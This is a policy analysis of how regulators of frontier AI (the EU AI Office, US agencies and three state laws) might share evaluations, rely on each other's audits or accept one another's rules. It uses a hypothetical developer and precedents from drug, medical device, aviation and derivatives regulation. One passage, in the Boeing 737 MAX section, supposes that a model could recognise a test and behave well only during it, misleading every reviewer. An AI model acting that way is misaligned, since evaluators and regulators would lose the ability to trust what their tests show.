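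Larch can probably avoid the problem by summarising its own tests and leaving out the classified one. If its own assessment relied on the federal result, the summary would have to omit the most important fact. The New York and Illinois statutes lack California's exception for conflicts with federal contracts, so in those states Larch would have to argue that federal secrecy law overrides the state duty. It would very likely win, since states cannot require anybody to disclose classified information to people without clearance. An express exception in each statute would make that argument unnecessary.

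### What the AI Office can demand

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce AI Act duties that had already applied for a year. Article 91 now lets it demand documents and information, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and demand access, and Article 93 lets it require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Failing to comply can bring the 3% fine.

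The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Access can go well beyond an ordinary user account:

- the model's weights and source code
- the infrastructure that hosts it
- the means to inspect and change the system's state while evaluators use it
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the developer must ensure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede it. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. In urgent cases, it can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings, if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage. This power to block a release does not require developers to ask permission in advance.

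The Commission says it prefers technical talks with developers and may use its formal powers when talks are not enough. Staffing may also limit what it can do. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

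The Digital Omnibus on AI made a second change to the Act. The EU published it on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The AI Office alone now supervises AI systems built on a model from the same company or group, and AI systems within the largest online platforms and search engines, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). If Larch sells a chatbot that runs on Larch 5, it will mostly deal with the AI Office about both the chatbot and the model, although the European Parliament's summary mentions exceptions. The Belgian grid company's system would not qualify on that ground, because the system and its model come from different companies.

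The Omnibus is known mainly for delaying the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems. Lawfare points out that the Commission's proposed delay did not directly affect Articles 91 to 93. The delay therefore gave developers of frontier models no extra time.

### An American ban against a European order

A true conflict would most plausibly arise if the US restricted foreigners' access to a model that the AI Office had ordered the developer to open. Events in 2026 came close to this. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports that the Commission tried for weeks that spring to get access to Anthropic's Mythos without success, while OpenAI was sharing its own cybersecurity model with the AI Office. Anthropic then agreed to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead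 of Wider Release* (1 June 2026).

The export directive came eleven days later and covered foreign persons worldwide, according to Mayer Brown. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the order cut off ENISA along with the rest of Europe, and that EU officials raised the matter with the White House. A commentator for IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, objected that the directive sorted people by nationality instead of by threat, denying the models to a French security expert who protected a power grid but not addressing an American criminal.

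Anthropic did not face incompatible American and European orders when Europe lost access, because in June EU officials could ask for access but could not compel it. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, 33 days after Commerce lifted the licence requirement. A legal conflict has been possible since then, but it would require a new American restriction and a formal European demand for the same model at the same time.

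Suppose this happens to Larch in September 2028. Commerce requires a licence before any foreign person uses Larch 5, and the Commission orders Larch to give its evaluators access to the weights by 30 September. The EU regulation has no exception for a developer whose own government forbids access. Larch has several ways to respond, none of them good:

- It can apply for a licence, but Commerce may refuse or take too long.
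- It can ask the Commission for more time. The regulation allows extensions for good reasons and tells the Commission to consider all relevant facts and law when it sets a deadline, which could include the American ban.
- It can propose that American experts test the model in the United States. The Commission chooses its own experts, however, and sending them the technical results might need a licence as well.
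- It can withdraw the model from the EU. This would end future sales there, but the Commission has five years to fine a developer for past conduct.

If nobody gave way, Larch would probably obey the United States. A wilful breach of American export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, while refusing the Commission could cost the company $120 million. No court has authority over both governments, so the dispute would end in negotiation, as it did in June.

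The risk of conflict depends on how much access the Commission wants. Under Commerce's older advice on cloud software, evaluators in Brussels could usually test a model over the internet without a licence, but receiving its weights or source code might require one. The Commission could reduce the risk by starting with remote tests and asking for weights only if those tests were not enough.

Demands for documents could also place a developer under conflicting obligations. A developer that takes part in federal testing may receive classified results. If the Commission used Article 91 to demand the results of every test of Larch 5, Larch could hand over its own results but not the government's. The EU Code's national security exception for Model Reports does not clearly cover a formal demand under the Act.

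Commerce could prevent most of these conflicts with a standing exemption for named evaluators from allied regulators, similar to the one it gave trusted partners in June. The exemption would need careful conditions on logging. The Commission may order a developer to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's evaluators, to the extent that confidentiality requires. American officials who let foreign evaluators handle the weights would probably insist on a record of everything they did. If each side held to its rule, Larch would again face conflicting obligations, even with a licence. The two sides could agree on a sealed log that neither Larch nor Commerce could open unless somebody copied the weights.

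## When one regulator relies on another's evidence

The Commission might not need the weights of Larch 5 if American officials had already tested the model and would share their findings. The World Health Organization (WHO) calls this practice "reliance", which its 2021 guidance defines as giving "significant weight" to another authority's assessment while remaining responsible for one's own decision.

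Recognition goes further than reliance, because the regulator accepts the other authority's decision instead of making its own. If the AI Office relied on the American results, it would read them and then judge for itself whether Larch 5 was safe enough. If it recognised an American clearance, that clearance would also be valid in Europe. WHO notes that recognition usually needs binding legal provisions, whereas a regulator can often start relying on others under existing laws.

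An abridged review lies between the two. The *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), from IMDRF, a forum of device regulators, gives Singapore as an example. A company whose device is already approved by a listed foreign authority sends Singapore's agency proof of that approval and a summary of the technical documents. The agency then does a shorter review, but it can ask for more information and makes the final decision.

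### From another agency's test to one's own decision

Suppose CAISI tests Larch 5 in February 2028 and the AI Office wants to use the results. The two agencies must first establish what the tests covered. If CAISI tested for risks from biological weapons and hacking but not large-scale manipulation, the AI Office can rely on the results only for those first two risks. IMDRF describes a regulator whose partner exempts low-risk devices from registration. The regulator relies on the partner only for the riskier devices, since nobody has assessed the others.

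The AI Office then needs the full report, because a pass alone would not show how many attempts the testers made, which tools they gave the model or how much expert help they had. WHO considers lack of access to complete assessments a major barrier to reliance, and suggests that regulators get the assessments from the manufacturer or sign confidentiality agreements with each other. For AI, classified results would be the hardest to share.

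The relying regulator then checks that both agencies are dealing with the same product. For a drug, WHO wants the same ingredients, strength, manufacturing process and intended use, among other things. For an AI model, the check would include the weights, the filters, the hidden instructions it runs under and the tools it can use. Matching weights are not enough. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so one test of its knowledge of pathogens could serve for both, but a test of Fable's safeguards would reveal little about Mythos.

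Each regulator still makes its own decision. The AI Office might accept CAISI's measurements and still find the risk unacceptable, because European law covers harms that American officials were not asked to consider. It should also be free to reopen the decision when the model changes or new evidence appears. WHO asks drug manufacturers to point out anything they have learned since the original application, and warns that versions of a product can diverge if countries approve different changes over time. Versions of an AI model could diverge faster than versions of a drug, because a developer may change a model's filters several times in a month.

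WHO also recommends relying on the original assessment where possible, although it accepts that a regulator may sometimes have to use a decision that itself relied on another regulator's work. A long chain of such decisions can look like broad agreement even if only one agency has examined the product.

### Drug plants and device factories

The European Union and the United States have shared inspections of drug plants since November 2017. They call the arrangement mutual recognition, but it covers only inspections. Each side still decides for itself whether to approve a drug, so for approvals the arrangement works as reliance. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), neither side expects to repeat an inspection that the other has carried out in its own territory, though either may inspect there at any time. European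 importers can also stop retesting batches that American manufacturers have already tested.

This trust took a long time to build. The two sides signed an agreement in 1998 that they never fully implemented. Under the revised version, the FDA assessed each EU member state's inspectorate separately. It accepted seven of the current members in November 2017 and the last, Slovakia, in July 2019. It finished the assessments for animal medicines only in May 2026, and the agreement still does not cover human vaccines. The regulators also had to sign a confidentiality commitment before they could exchange full inspection reports (Citeline, *EU, US Commit To Sharing Full Inspection Reports*).

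The clearest figure on avoided inspections is from 2019, when the FDA cut its routine inspections in the EU by 25% because of the agreement, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. Later figures count the partner inspections that the FDA used, not the trips it avoided. The FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* lists 393 of these for fiscal 2025, including 368 routine inspections in the EU. The FDA's own inspectors made 227 visits in the EU that year, including visits to device factories, which the agreement does not cover. Without the agreement, the FDA would have had to visit more plants, but probably not 368 more in one year.

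A second FDA publication, the *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*, gives a much lower number, with 61 partner inspections in fiscal 2025 compared with 1,248 by the FDA itself. It covers a narrower range of products, which may explain part of the difference between the two publications. RAPS reported that the FDA reviewed 109 inspections by EU authorities in fiscal 2019.

In fiscal 2025 the FDA also used a record 69 inspections by partner regulators when it evaluated plants named in pending drug applications. These made up 19% of its 367 evaluations, and the rest were its own visits and reviews of records. The FDA used this evidence about firms directly in deciding whether to approve their products, and a shared audit could work the same way for AI.

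A drug regulator tends either to rely entirely on another regulator's inspection of a plant or to carry out a full inspection itself. The *Annual Inspection Survey* by EFPIA, the European drug industry's association, indicates that foreign authorities that did inspect in 2025 generally did not shorten the visit or narrow its scope. EFPIA's members would like fewer inspections, but they are also well placed to know how long each one lasts.

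Medical device regulators have a more ambitious scheme. Under the FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*, one audit of a manufacturer can satisfy the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The auditors are private organisations, which the regulators jointly recognise and then assess every year. The FDA may accept the audit in place of its own routine inspection, but it still inspects companies under its radiation rules.

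A manufacturer that sells in all five markets could in principle replace five audits with one. The real saving is smaller because the five regulators would not all have visited in the same year. The FDA's page on the programme gives no count of inspections avoided.

Both schemes share evidence about how a company runs its plants but leave the approval of each product to national regulators. IMDRF suggests that a regulator whose law does not yet allow full recognition can start in a similar way, by recognising audit results and shortening its product reviews immediately while it seeks the legal power to recognise product decisions.

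### Audits, tests and incident reports for AI

No government yet accepts a frontier AI safety audit done for another government's law. A developer could try to use the same auditor for Illinois and for the White House's request. The auditor would check once whether the developer follows its safety framework, then add a short section on whatever each government asks for separately.

The governments would also have to agree on who may do the audit. Faveri and colleagues report that companies do not know which firms to hire to check that they comply with the many AI rules and standards. A joint list of recognised auditors, like the one for devices, would help companies choose and would prevent conflicts in which three states have no acceptable auditor in common.

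Government institutes have made more progress with testing. The American and British institutes tested an Anthropic model together in 2024, before its release, and then did the same with OpenAI's o1. Anthropic says both governments also helped test the safeguards of Fable 5 in 2026. An international network of AI institutes has run joint exercises since late 2024, and found early on that small differences in method could change the results. This is work-sharing, in which agencies do a task together, but it falls short of reliance in WHO's sense because none of these institutes was deciding whether to approve the model.

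Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, went further, proposing that regulators use independent tests, including those by the institutes, to decide whether to authorise a release. The paper also proposed an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to harmonise national rules and monitor compliance. Such an agency could spare countries from assessing one another in pairs, which took the FDA almost two years for human medicines alone. However, it would need the cooperation of governments that currently restrict each other's access to models.

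Incident reporting is further behind. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led international forum, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. A portal for passing reports between governments is of little use if most governments do not collect any.

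In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single EU portal for incident reports, to be run by ENISA. A company would file once, and the portal would send the information to each authority entitled to it. The proposal covers reports required by rules on cybersecurity, personal data, financial firms and critical services, but not the serious incident reports required by the AI Act. If hackers stole Larch 5's weights along with customers' data, Larch could use the portal for the privacy and cybersecurity reports but would still have to report to the AI Office separately.

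A shared portal would let a company report an incident once, but each authority could still keep its own definition of an incident and its own deadline. The portal would also hold details of unfixed weaknesses at many companies, which would make it attractive to hackers.

### What a second review catches

Relying on another regulator's evidence saves money by removing a second check, but that check is sometimes valuable. The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic defence of duplication in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). Engineers add backup parts so that one failure does not disable the whole machine. Landau argued that government agencies also fail, and that a reformer who removes every overlap leaves nothing to catch their mistakes. He saw the American Constitution, with its two legislative chambers and separate branches, as deliberately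 redundant.

His argument depends on the parts failing independently. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of a model's serious faults. If a second regulator relies on that review, 20% still get through. If the second regulator instead runs its own review with the same miss rate, and its mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's, only 4% (0.2 × 0.2) get through.

In practice, two reviewers often overlook the same things. If p is the share of faults that each misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

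p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this comes to 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, or 12%. Out of every 100 faults, the second reviewer catches 8 that the first missed, half as many as it would if it were independent.

| Arrangement | Faults missed |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, on whom the other regulator relies | 20% |
| Two independent reviewers | 4% |
| Two reviewers whose misses correlate at 0.5 | 12% |
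| The same, but the second repeats only the tests that cover half the faults | 16% |
| Two careless reviewers who each miss 35%, correlated at 0.5 | 23.6% |

The last row reflects an objection by Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear security. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned that people may take less care when they know somebody else is also checking. If both reviewers relax enough, the pair does worse than one careful reviewer. A second reviewer with the power to block a release also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of safe models, and their errors are independent, almost 10% of safe models will face a wrong objection.

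Whether the second assessment is worth paying for depends on how much harm the faults could do. Suppose a new model has two serious faults on average and a second assessment costs $1 million, as in the earlier cost example. An independent assessment would catch an extra 0.32 faults per model, at about $3.1 million each. With a correlation of 0.5, it would catch 0.16, at $6.25 million each. That price is low if a typical fault could help somebody build a weapon, but high if it only makes the model give rude answers.

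This complicates the case for cutting repeated model tests first. They are usually the most expensive duplicates, but they may also catch the most dangerous faults. The fourth row of the table shows a compromise, in which the second regulator repeats only the tests that cover half the faults. If those tests account for only a quarter of the cost of a full repeat, the regulator still gets half the benefit.

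### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities have relied on one another for decades. The country where a manufacturer is based certifies a new aircraft, and other countries validate the certificate, usually after examining only selected features. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and authorities in Europe and elsewhere relied largely on that work when they accepted the aircraft.

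The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. False readings set off the software before crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, reported in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents had not presented MCAS to the FAA as a complete function, and that the FAA knew too little about it to assess Boeing's plans independently. Boeing had also changed the software during development without updating all the documents. The Seattle Times reported that the safety analysis described a system that could move the tail surface by 0.6 degrees at a time, but the final version could move it by 2.5 degrees.

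A foreign authority could therefore have read the whole American file and still missed the danger, because part of the file described an earlier version of the software. The authority would also have needed to check that the file matched the aircraft.

A full second review might have failed too. Foreign reviewers would have depended for much of their information on Boeing, which admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him. The authorities also shared an approach to certifying new versions of old aircraft, which the panel recommended they revise together. Relying on the same information and approach would have made them more likely to make the same mistakes, but they could still reach different conclusions. Brazil's regulator reportedly listed MCAS among the changes that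 pilots needed to learn about, while the FAA had agreed to leave it out of the training requirements.

The right to reopen a decision worked better. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, followed by the EU on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. The foreign authorities had relied on the FAA when they approved the aircraft, but they could ground it without waiting for the FAA to act.

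Other regulators were also less willing to rely on the FAA after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The EU's aviation agency refused to let the FAA approve the repairs on its behalf, examined the flight controls more broadly and ran its own test flights. It cleared the aircraft on 27 January 2021, 70 days after the FAA, and required the same physical changes. The main differences were that European pilots could silence a false stall warning and could not use the autopilot for certain precise landings. Boeing also agreed to make the aircraft better able to cope with sensor failures. Canada did its own review and let flights resume a week before the EU.

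These gains are modest for a ten-week delay, but the FAA had by then spent 20 months on an aircraft that the whole industry was watching. A second regulator reviewing a routine certification would probably find more faults, because far fewer people would already have looked for them.

Reviewers of AI models could easily share blind spots. They depend on the developer for facts about training, and may use the same public tests or hire the same few testing companies. A model that can recognise a test and behave well during it could mislead all of them. An institute that reruns another's test suite will therefore learn less than one that runs a smaller test with its own questions and direct access to the model.

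For Larch 5, the AI Office could ask Larch for a signed list of every change to the weights, filters and tools since CAISI's tests. It could then rely on CAISI's results for whatever had stayed the same, and have its own testers focus on the changes and on the risks where a missed fault would do the most harm.

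## When compliance with one rule counts as compliance with another

If the AI Office relies on CAISI's tests of Larch 5, Larch may run fewer tests, but it still has to meet every European duty. Equivalence goes further than reliance, because the regulator treats compliance with another body's rule as compliance with its own. The statutory form of equivalence is called deemed compliance. All three state laws on frontier AI provide for it, but no developer appears to have been able to use it yet.

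### The three state clauses

California's clause covers reports of critical safety incidents and appears in section 22757.13 of SB 53, as reproduced by the legal research site CounselStack. The state's Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal text must set reporting standards "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The federal text does not have to require reports to California.

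A developer that wants to use the designated text declares this to the office. California then deems the developer compliant to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If the developer does not meet that standard, it also violates California law.

Choosing the federal route can cost a firm more than it saves. Suppose a designated federal rule gives Larch 48 hours to report an incident, California's own deadline is 15 days, and Larch takes 60 hours. If Larch had planned to send California a separate report, it would have broken only the federal rule. Because it chose the federal route, it has also broken state law and could owe up to $1 million. If the short state form it avoided cost $5,000 to prepare, and a late federal report always brought the full state fine, the federal route would save money only if Larch was late in fewer than one in 200 incidents.

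New York's clause, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), is almost the same, but a developer that uses it must send the state a copy of each federal incident report when it sends the original. New York therefore gives up its own form and deadline but still gets the information. California might not hear about the incident at all, and its yearly public summary, which begins in 2027, covers only incidents that the office has reviewed. New York's clause covers only the basic reporting duty, so a developer that uses it would probably still owe any further reports that New York's office requires under its separate rulemaking power, set out in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026).

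Illinois's clause is wider but harder to satisfy. The Illinois General Assembly's text requires the federal standard to match the state's incident reporting, address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways, and include independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the audits must be at least as rigorous as the state's. A federal rule that covered only incident reports could therefore qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois.

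| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | Optional, by regulation | Optional, by regulation | Mandatory, on the agency's website |
| What the federal standard must match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, treatment of catastrophic risk, audits |
| What the developer is deemed to comply with | The section on incidents | The subdivision on incident reports | "This Act" |
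| Copies of federal reports to the state | Not required | Required | Not required |
| If the standard no longer qualifies | The office must revoke the regulation | The office must revoke the regulation | The agency must update its guidance |

Read strictly, the audit condition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) requires a federal audit to cover more than the state's own audit does. The state audit covers the section on frameworks and model reports, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. The federal standard must require an audit of incident reporting too.

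The benefit to a developer is also larger than in the other two states. A firm-level assessment costs $2 million a year in the earlier example, so Larch could save up to that much by having one audit instead of two, which is twice the maximum fine for a first violation. Any further saving depends on what "this Act" means. If the phrase is taken literally, a developer that fully met the federal standard would not even have to file the Illinois disclosure statement or pay the fee. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reads the clause more narrowly, as covering only the corresponding state requirements. That reading fits the words "to the extent" better, and it is hard to believe that the legislature meant to waive a fee because of a federal rule on audits.

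### Whether any federal text qualifies

No state appears to have designated a federal standard by early December 2026. In California, Cal OES's page for developers, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, describes the state's own portal and mentions no federal alternative. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), published on 1 September, treats designation as a future step. The clauses in New York and Illinois take effect only in January 2027. Illinois must then designate at least one federal text, but it cannot do so if none meets the conditions.

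The obvious candidate is the voluntary testing framework that the administration finished in August under the June order. A voluntary framework could still qualify, because all three statutes accept guidance documents that only state a standard. The larger problem is that the framework, as the Federation of American Scientists describes it, covers government access to models before release, whereas the states want a standard for reporting what goes wrong, often after release. Nothing public suggests that the framework includes incident reports.

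The framework is also secret, and the White House would not disclose who had seen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers. A state official could hardly certify that an unseen text is equivalent to state law, and an attorney general could not easily sue a developer for breaching it.

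In July, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) suggested that a federal framework with audits, incident reports and risk assessments could satisfy Illinois's requirements. The September accord moved towards such a framework by relying on independent audits. According to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026), the White House presented the accord together with a new executive order. But the accord is a pledge signed by companies, which is not obviously a law, a regulation or a guidance document. Federal officials could make it more likely to qualify by publishing guidance that restates the commitments and adds a reporting deadline.

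None of the three states can designate the EU's rules, however strict they are, because the clauses refer only to federal texts. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), would let a developer meet certain duties by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The whole Act would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

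### Presumed and deemed compliance in the EU

The Code of Practice is the EU AI Act's weakest way of letting compliance with one rule count as compliance with another. Articles 53 and 55 let a developer rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request) is available. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. If Larch kept every promise in the Code, the AI Office could still find that Larch had assessed a risk badly, although the Commission would have to take Larch's commitments into account when setting a fine.

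A harmonised standard offers more protection, because a developer that follows one gets a presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers. The regulator then has to show that the developer has not complied. But a standard on model evaluations would create no presumption about weight security.

The strongest provision of this kind covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as software that scores loan applicants, to run a quality management system with 13 elements. Under Article 17(4), a financial firm that complies with the governance rules in EU financial law counts as having met ten of them, including document-keeping and a clear allocation of responsibility among staff. The firm must still manage the AI system's risks, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. These exceptions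 seem sound, because the governance rules control how a bank is run, and a well-run bank can still have a scoring model that treats some applicants unfairly.

The Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules, so there is little evidence yet of how this provision works in practice. It also does not apply to general-purpose models as such. Still, it is the closest thing in AI law to a firm-level rule that replaces part of another regime, and its drafters excluded the duties most closely tied to the product.

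### Rule by rule or by outcome

A regulator can test whether another set of rules is equivalent to its own in two ways. It can compare the two sets item by item, and accept the other set only if each item is at least as strict as its own. Or it can compare the overall protection they give the public, and accept the other set if the expected harm that remains under it is no greater than under its own rules, even if some items are weaker.

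American derivatives regulators have used both approaches for more than a decade. After the financial crisis, Congress gave the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) power over swaps, which are contracts to exchange payments linked to interest rates, currencies and other prices. Many dealers were foreign banks that already had regulators at home. In 2013 the CFTC introduced "substituted compliance", which lets a foreign dealer follow its home rules instead of the CFTC's where the commission has found them comparable and comprehensive. The CFTC compared the rules category by category but did not require them to be identical.

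Christopher Giancarlo, then chairman of the CFTC, argued in a 2018 white paper that the CFTC's assessment of foreign rules had become too much like a line-by-line comparison, and that it should defer to foreign regulators whose rules achieved comparable outcomes. In July 2020 the commission voted three to two for a rule that made comparable outcomes part of the standard. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates swaps based on single shares and bonds, also looks at outcomes. But its orders list the foreign provisions a dealer must obey to qualify, so a dealer that breaks one of them can no longer use foreign compliance to satisfy the matching American duty. California's phrase "to the extent" has the same effect.

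A dispute over clearing houses shows how the tests can give different results. A clearing house stands between buyers and sellers and holds collateral, called margin, in case one of them fails to pay. For exchange-traded contracts, EU rules required enough margin to cover two days of price movements but let the positions of a broker's clients offset one another. American rules required enough for only one day but did not allow that offsetting.

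Suppose one of a broker's clients has bought 100 contracts and another has sold 80, and each contract needs $10 of margin to cover one day or about $14 to cover two. The American method collects one day's margin on all 180 contracts, or $1,800. The European method offsets the sold contracts against the bought ones and collects two days' margin on the remaining 20, or about $280. If both clients had bought, the American method would still collect $1,800, but the European method would collect about $2,520. In an item-by-item comparison, the American rules fall short because they require one day's margin instead of two. A comparison of outcomes could favour either method, depending on what the clients hold. After about three years of talks, the two sides agreed in February 2016 that the EU would accept the American method for clients' positions but require two days' cover for the brokers' own.

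The states' phrase "substantially equivalent" could support either test. It refers to standards and requirements, which suggests comparing the rules item by item, with some tolerance for differences. Illinois's condition about the "ways" of addressing risk suggests this even more clearly. On that reading, New York might reject a federal rule that allowed 96 hours for a first report instead of its own 72, even if the rule also gave officials live access to the developer's logs, from which they could learn more, and sooner.

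Comparing rules by their outcomes is harder for frontier AI than for swaps. Swaps regulators can calculate how much margin each method would have collected last year, but catastrophic AI incidents are too rare to show which reporting rule prevents more deaths. AI regulators could instead run drills in which they give a developer an invented incident and measure how many hours pass before an official with the power to act has the essential facts. This would compare the two reporting systems on something closely related to preventing harm.

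### The Swiss stock exchange

Equivalence can end for reasons unrelated to the rules being compared. Since January 2018, EU law has required investment firms to trade certain shares only on EU venues or on foreign exchanges the European Commission has recognised as equivalent. In December 2017 the Commission recognised exchanges in the United States, Hong Kong and Australia without a time limit. It recognised Swiss exchanges for only one year, and linked an extension to progress on a broader treaty on Swiss-EU relations.

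The treaty talks went slowly. The Commission extended the recognition by six months and then let it lapse on 30 June 2019, although it had not found that Swiss supervision of the exchanges had worsened.

Switzerland had prepared for this. From 1 July it barred EU venues from trading the shares of Swiss companies. The EU's requirement did not cover shares that were no longer regularly traded in the EU, so European firms could keep buying Swiss shares in Zurich, and much of the trading moved there. The Swiss exchange did well only because its government could retaliate in a way that happened to stop the EU rule from applying. An AI developer would have no such remedy if the EU accepted American model tests as equivalent and then withdrew its acceptance during a tariff dispute.

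The state clauses are better protected in this respect. California and New York must revoke a designation when the federal text stops meeting the statutory conditions, and those conditions concern only the text's content. The offices could still repeal a designation for other reasons through ordinary rulemaking, but they would have to do so publicly and give reasons that a court could review.

### A firm-level standard in place of a model-level duty

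Comparing a rule about the company with a rule about one model is harder than comparing two rules of the same kind. This problem could arise under the current Illinois Act. Suppose Congress passes a law that requires every large developer to follow a safety framework, report incidents and be audited yearly, but does not require a report on each new model. The law might satisfy all the Illinois conditions, since none of them mentions model reports. Larch declares it will use the federal route, releases a new model on 1 March 2029 and publishes no transparency report.

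Larch would argue that it met the federal standard in full and that Illinois therefore deems it compliant with "this Act", including the duty to publish model reports. The state would answer that the federal law has no corresponding duty. The state has the better argument if the purpose of the clause is to avoid duplicate work, because Larch has not reported on its model at all. The Illinois agency could also refuse to designate the federal law, on the ground that it does not address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways. But Larch would then lose deemed compliance for its audit as well, even though the two audits overlap.

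The model report would summarise the new model's risks by the day of release. The audit would show only whether Larch had followed its procedures, perhaps ten months after the release, so it would not give the public the information it needs about the model.

Replacing an independent test would do more damage than replacing a report. Suppose Larch's own tests find 80% of dangerous faults when staff run them properly, which they do for 90% of models. Then 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 28% of faults get through. Now suppose the federal audit makes staff more careful, and a regulator's test of each model finds 80% of the faults Larch missed.

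| Arrangement | Dangerous faults that get through |
|---|---|
| Larch's tests alone | 28% |
| With the federal audit, which raises proper testing to 99% of models | 20.8% |
| With a perfect audit, which raises it to 100% | 20% |
| With the regulator's test of each model and no audit | 5.6% |
| With both | 4.2% |

An audit of whether Larch follows its procedures cannot bring the share of faults missed below 20%, because the procedures miss that many even when followed. A regulator that accepted the federal audit in place of its own test would let through almost four times as many faults as it would by running the test. The difference would be smaller if the regulator's testers tended to miss the same faults as Larch, or if the auditors also made Larch improve its tests.

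The FDA tried something similar with medical software in 2017, when it chose nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit and Roche, for a "precertification" pilot. It planned to examine each company's culture of quality and let those that did well release lower-risk software with a shorter review or none. The agency ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that it would need new powers from Congress to adopt the approach. The pilot showed that a regulator with a duty to judge products cannot choose on its own to judge companies instead. It did not establish whether good companies reliably make safe software.

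A firm-level standard can still replace part of a model approval. If the approval requires information about who can access the weights, and the model is stored on the same servers as the company's other models, the company's security certificate provides that information. The certificate cannot replace a finding about what the model can do unless the federal standard requires the company to produce that same finding for every model. In that case the duty applies to each model, even if the law calls it a firm-level duty. Counting a model approval towards a firm-level standard requires the same care, because approval of a finished model is poor evidence of how the company protects the next one during training.

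The CFTC, a US financial regulator, drew a similar line between duties on the whole dealer, such as risk management and having a compliance officer, and duties on individual transactions. In December 2013 it accepted many firm-level rules from six jurisdictions (Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland) in place of its own. It accepted transaction-level rules from only the EU and Japan, and only some of them. The difference may partly reflect how far each jurisdiction had got with its reforms, but the CFTC was able to accept firm-level rules without accepting transaction-level ones.

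### What a government gives up

Critics of equivalence worry that it lowers standards. The developer chooses whether to take the federal route, so it will take it when it is cheaper. That route may be cheaper because the developer does the same work only once, which is harmless, or because the federal rule requires less. Small concessions could also add up. If each regulator in a chain of five accepted a rule 5% weaker than the last, the final rule would keep only 0.95^5, or about 77%, of the original protection. The state clauses avoid such a chain because each office must compare the federal text directly with its own statute. The office could also publish the comparison item by item, so that outsiders can see which weaknesses it accepted.

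Equivalence can also make rules harder to change. Suppose California designated a federal rule that allowed ten days for reporting, then shortened its own deadline from 15 days to five. The office would have to revoke the designation, and developers would have another reason to lobby against the shorter deadline. Switching to state incident reports would cause little disruption, because a company can start filing a state form within days, but an audit takes months to arrange. Neither California nor New York provides a notice period, and Illinois does not specify when a developer loses its protection after the agency removes a standard from its website. Legislators could fix this by letting developers finish the current audit year under the old standard but requiring them to switch to state incident reports within 30 days.

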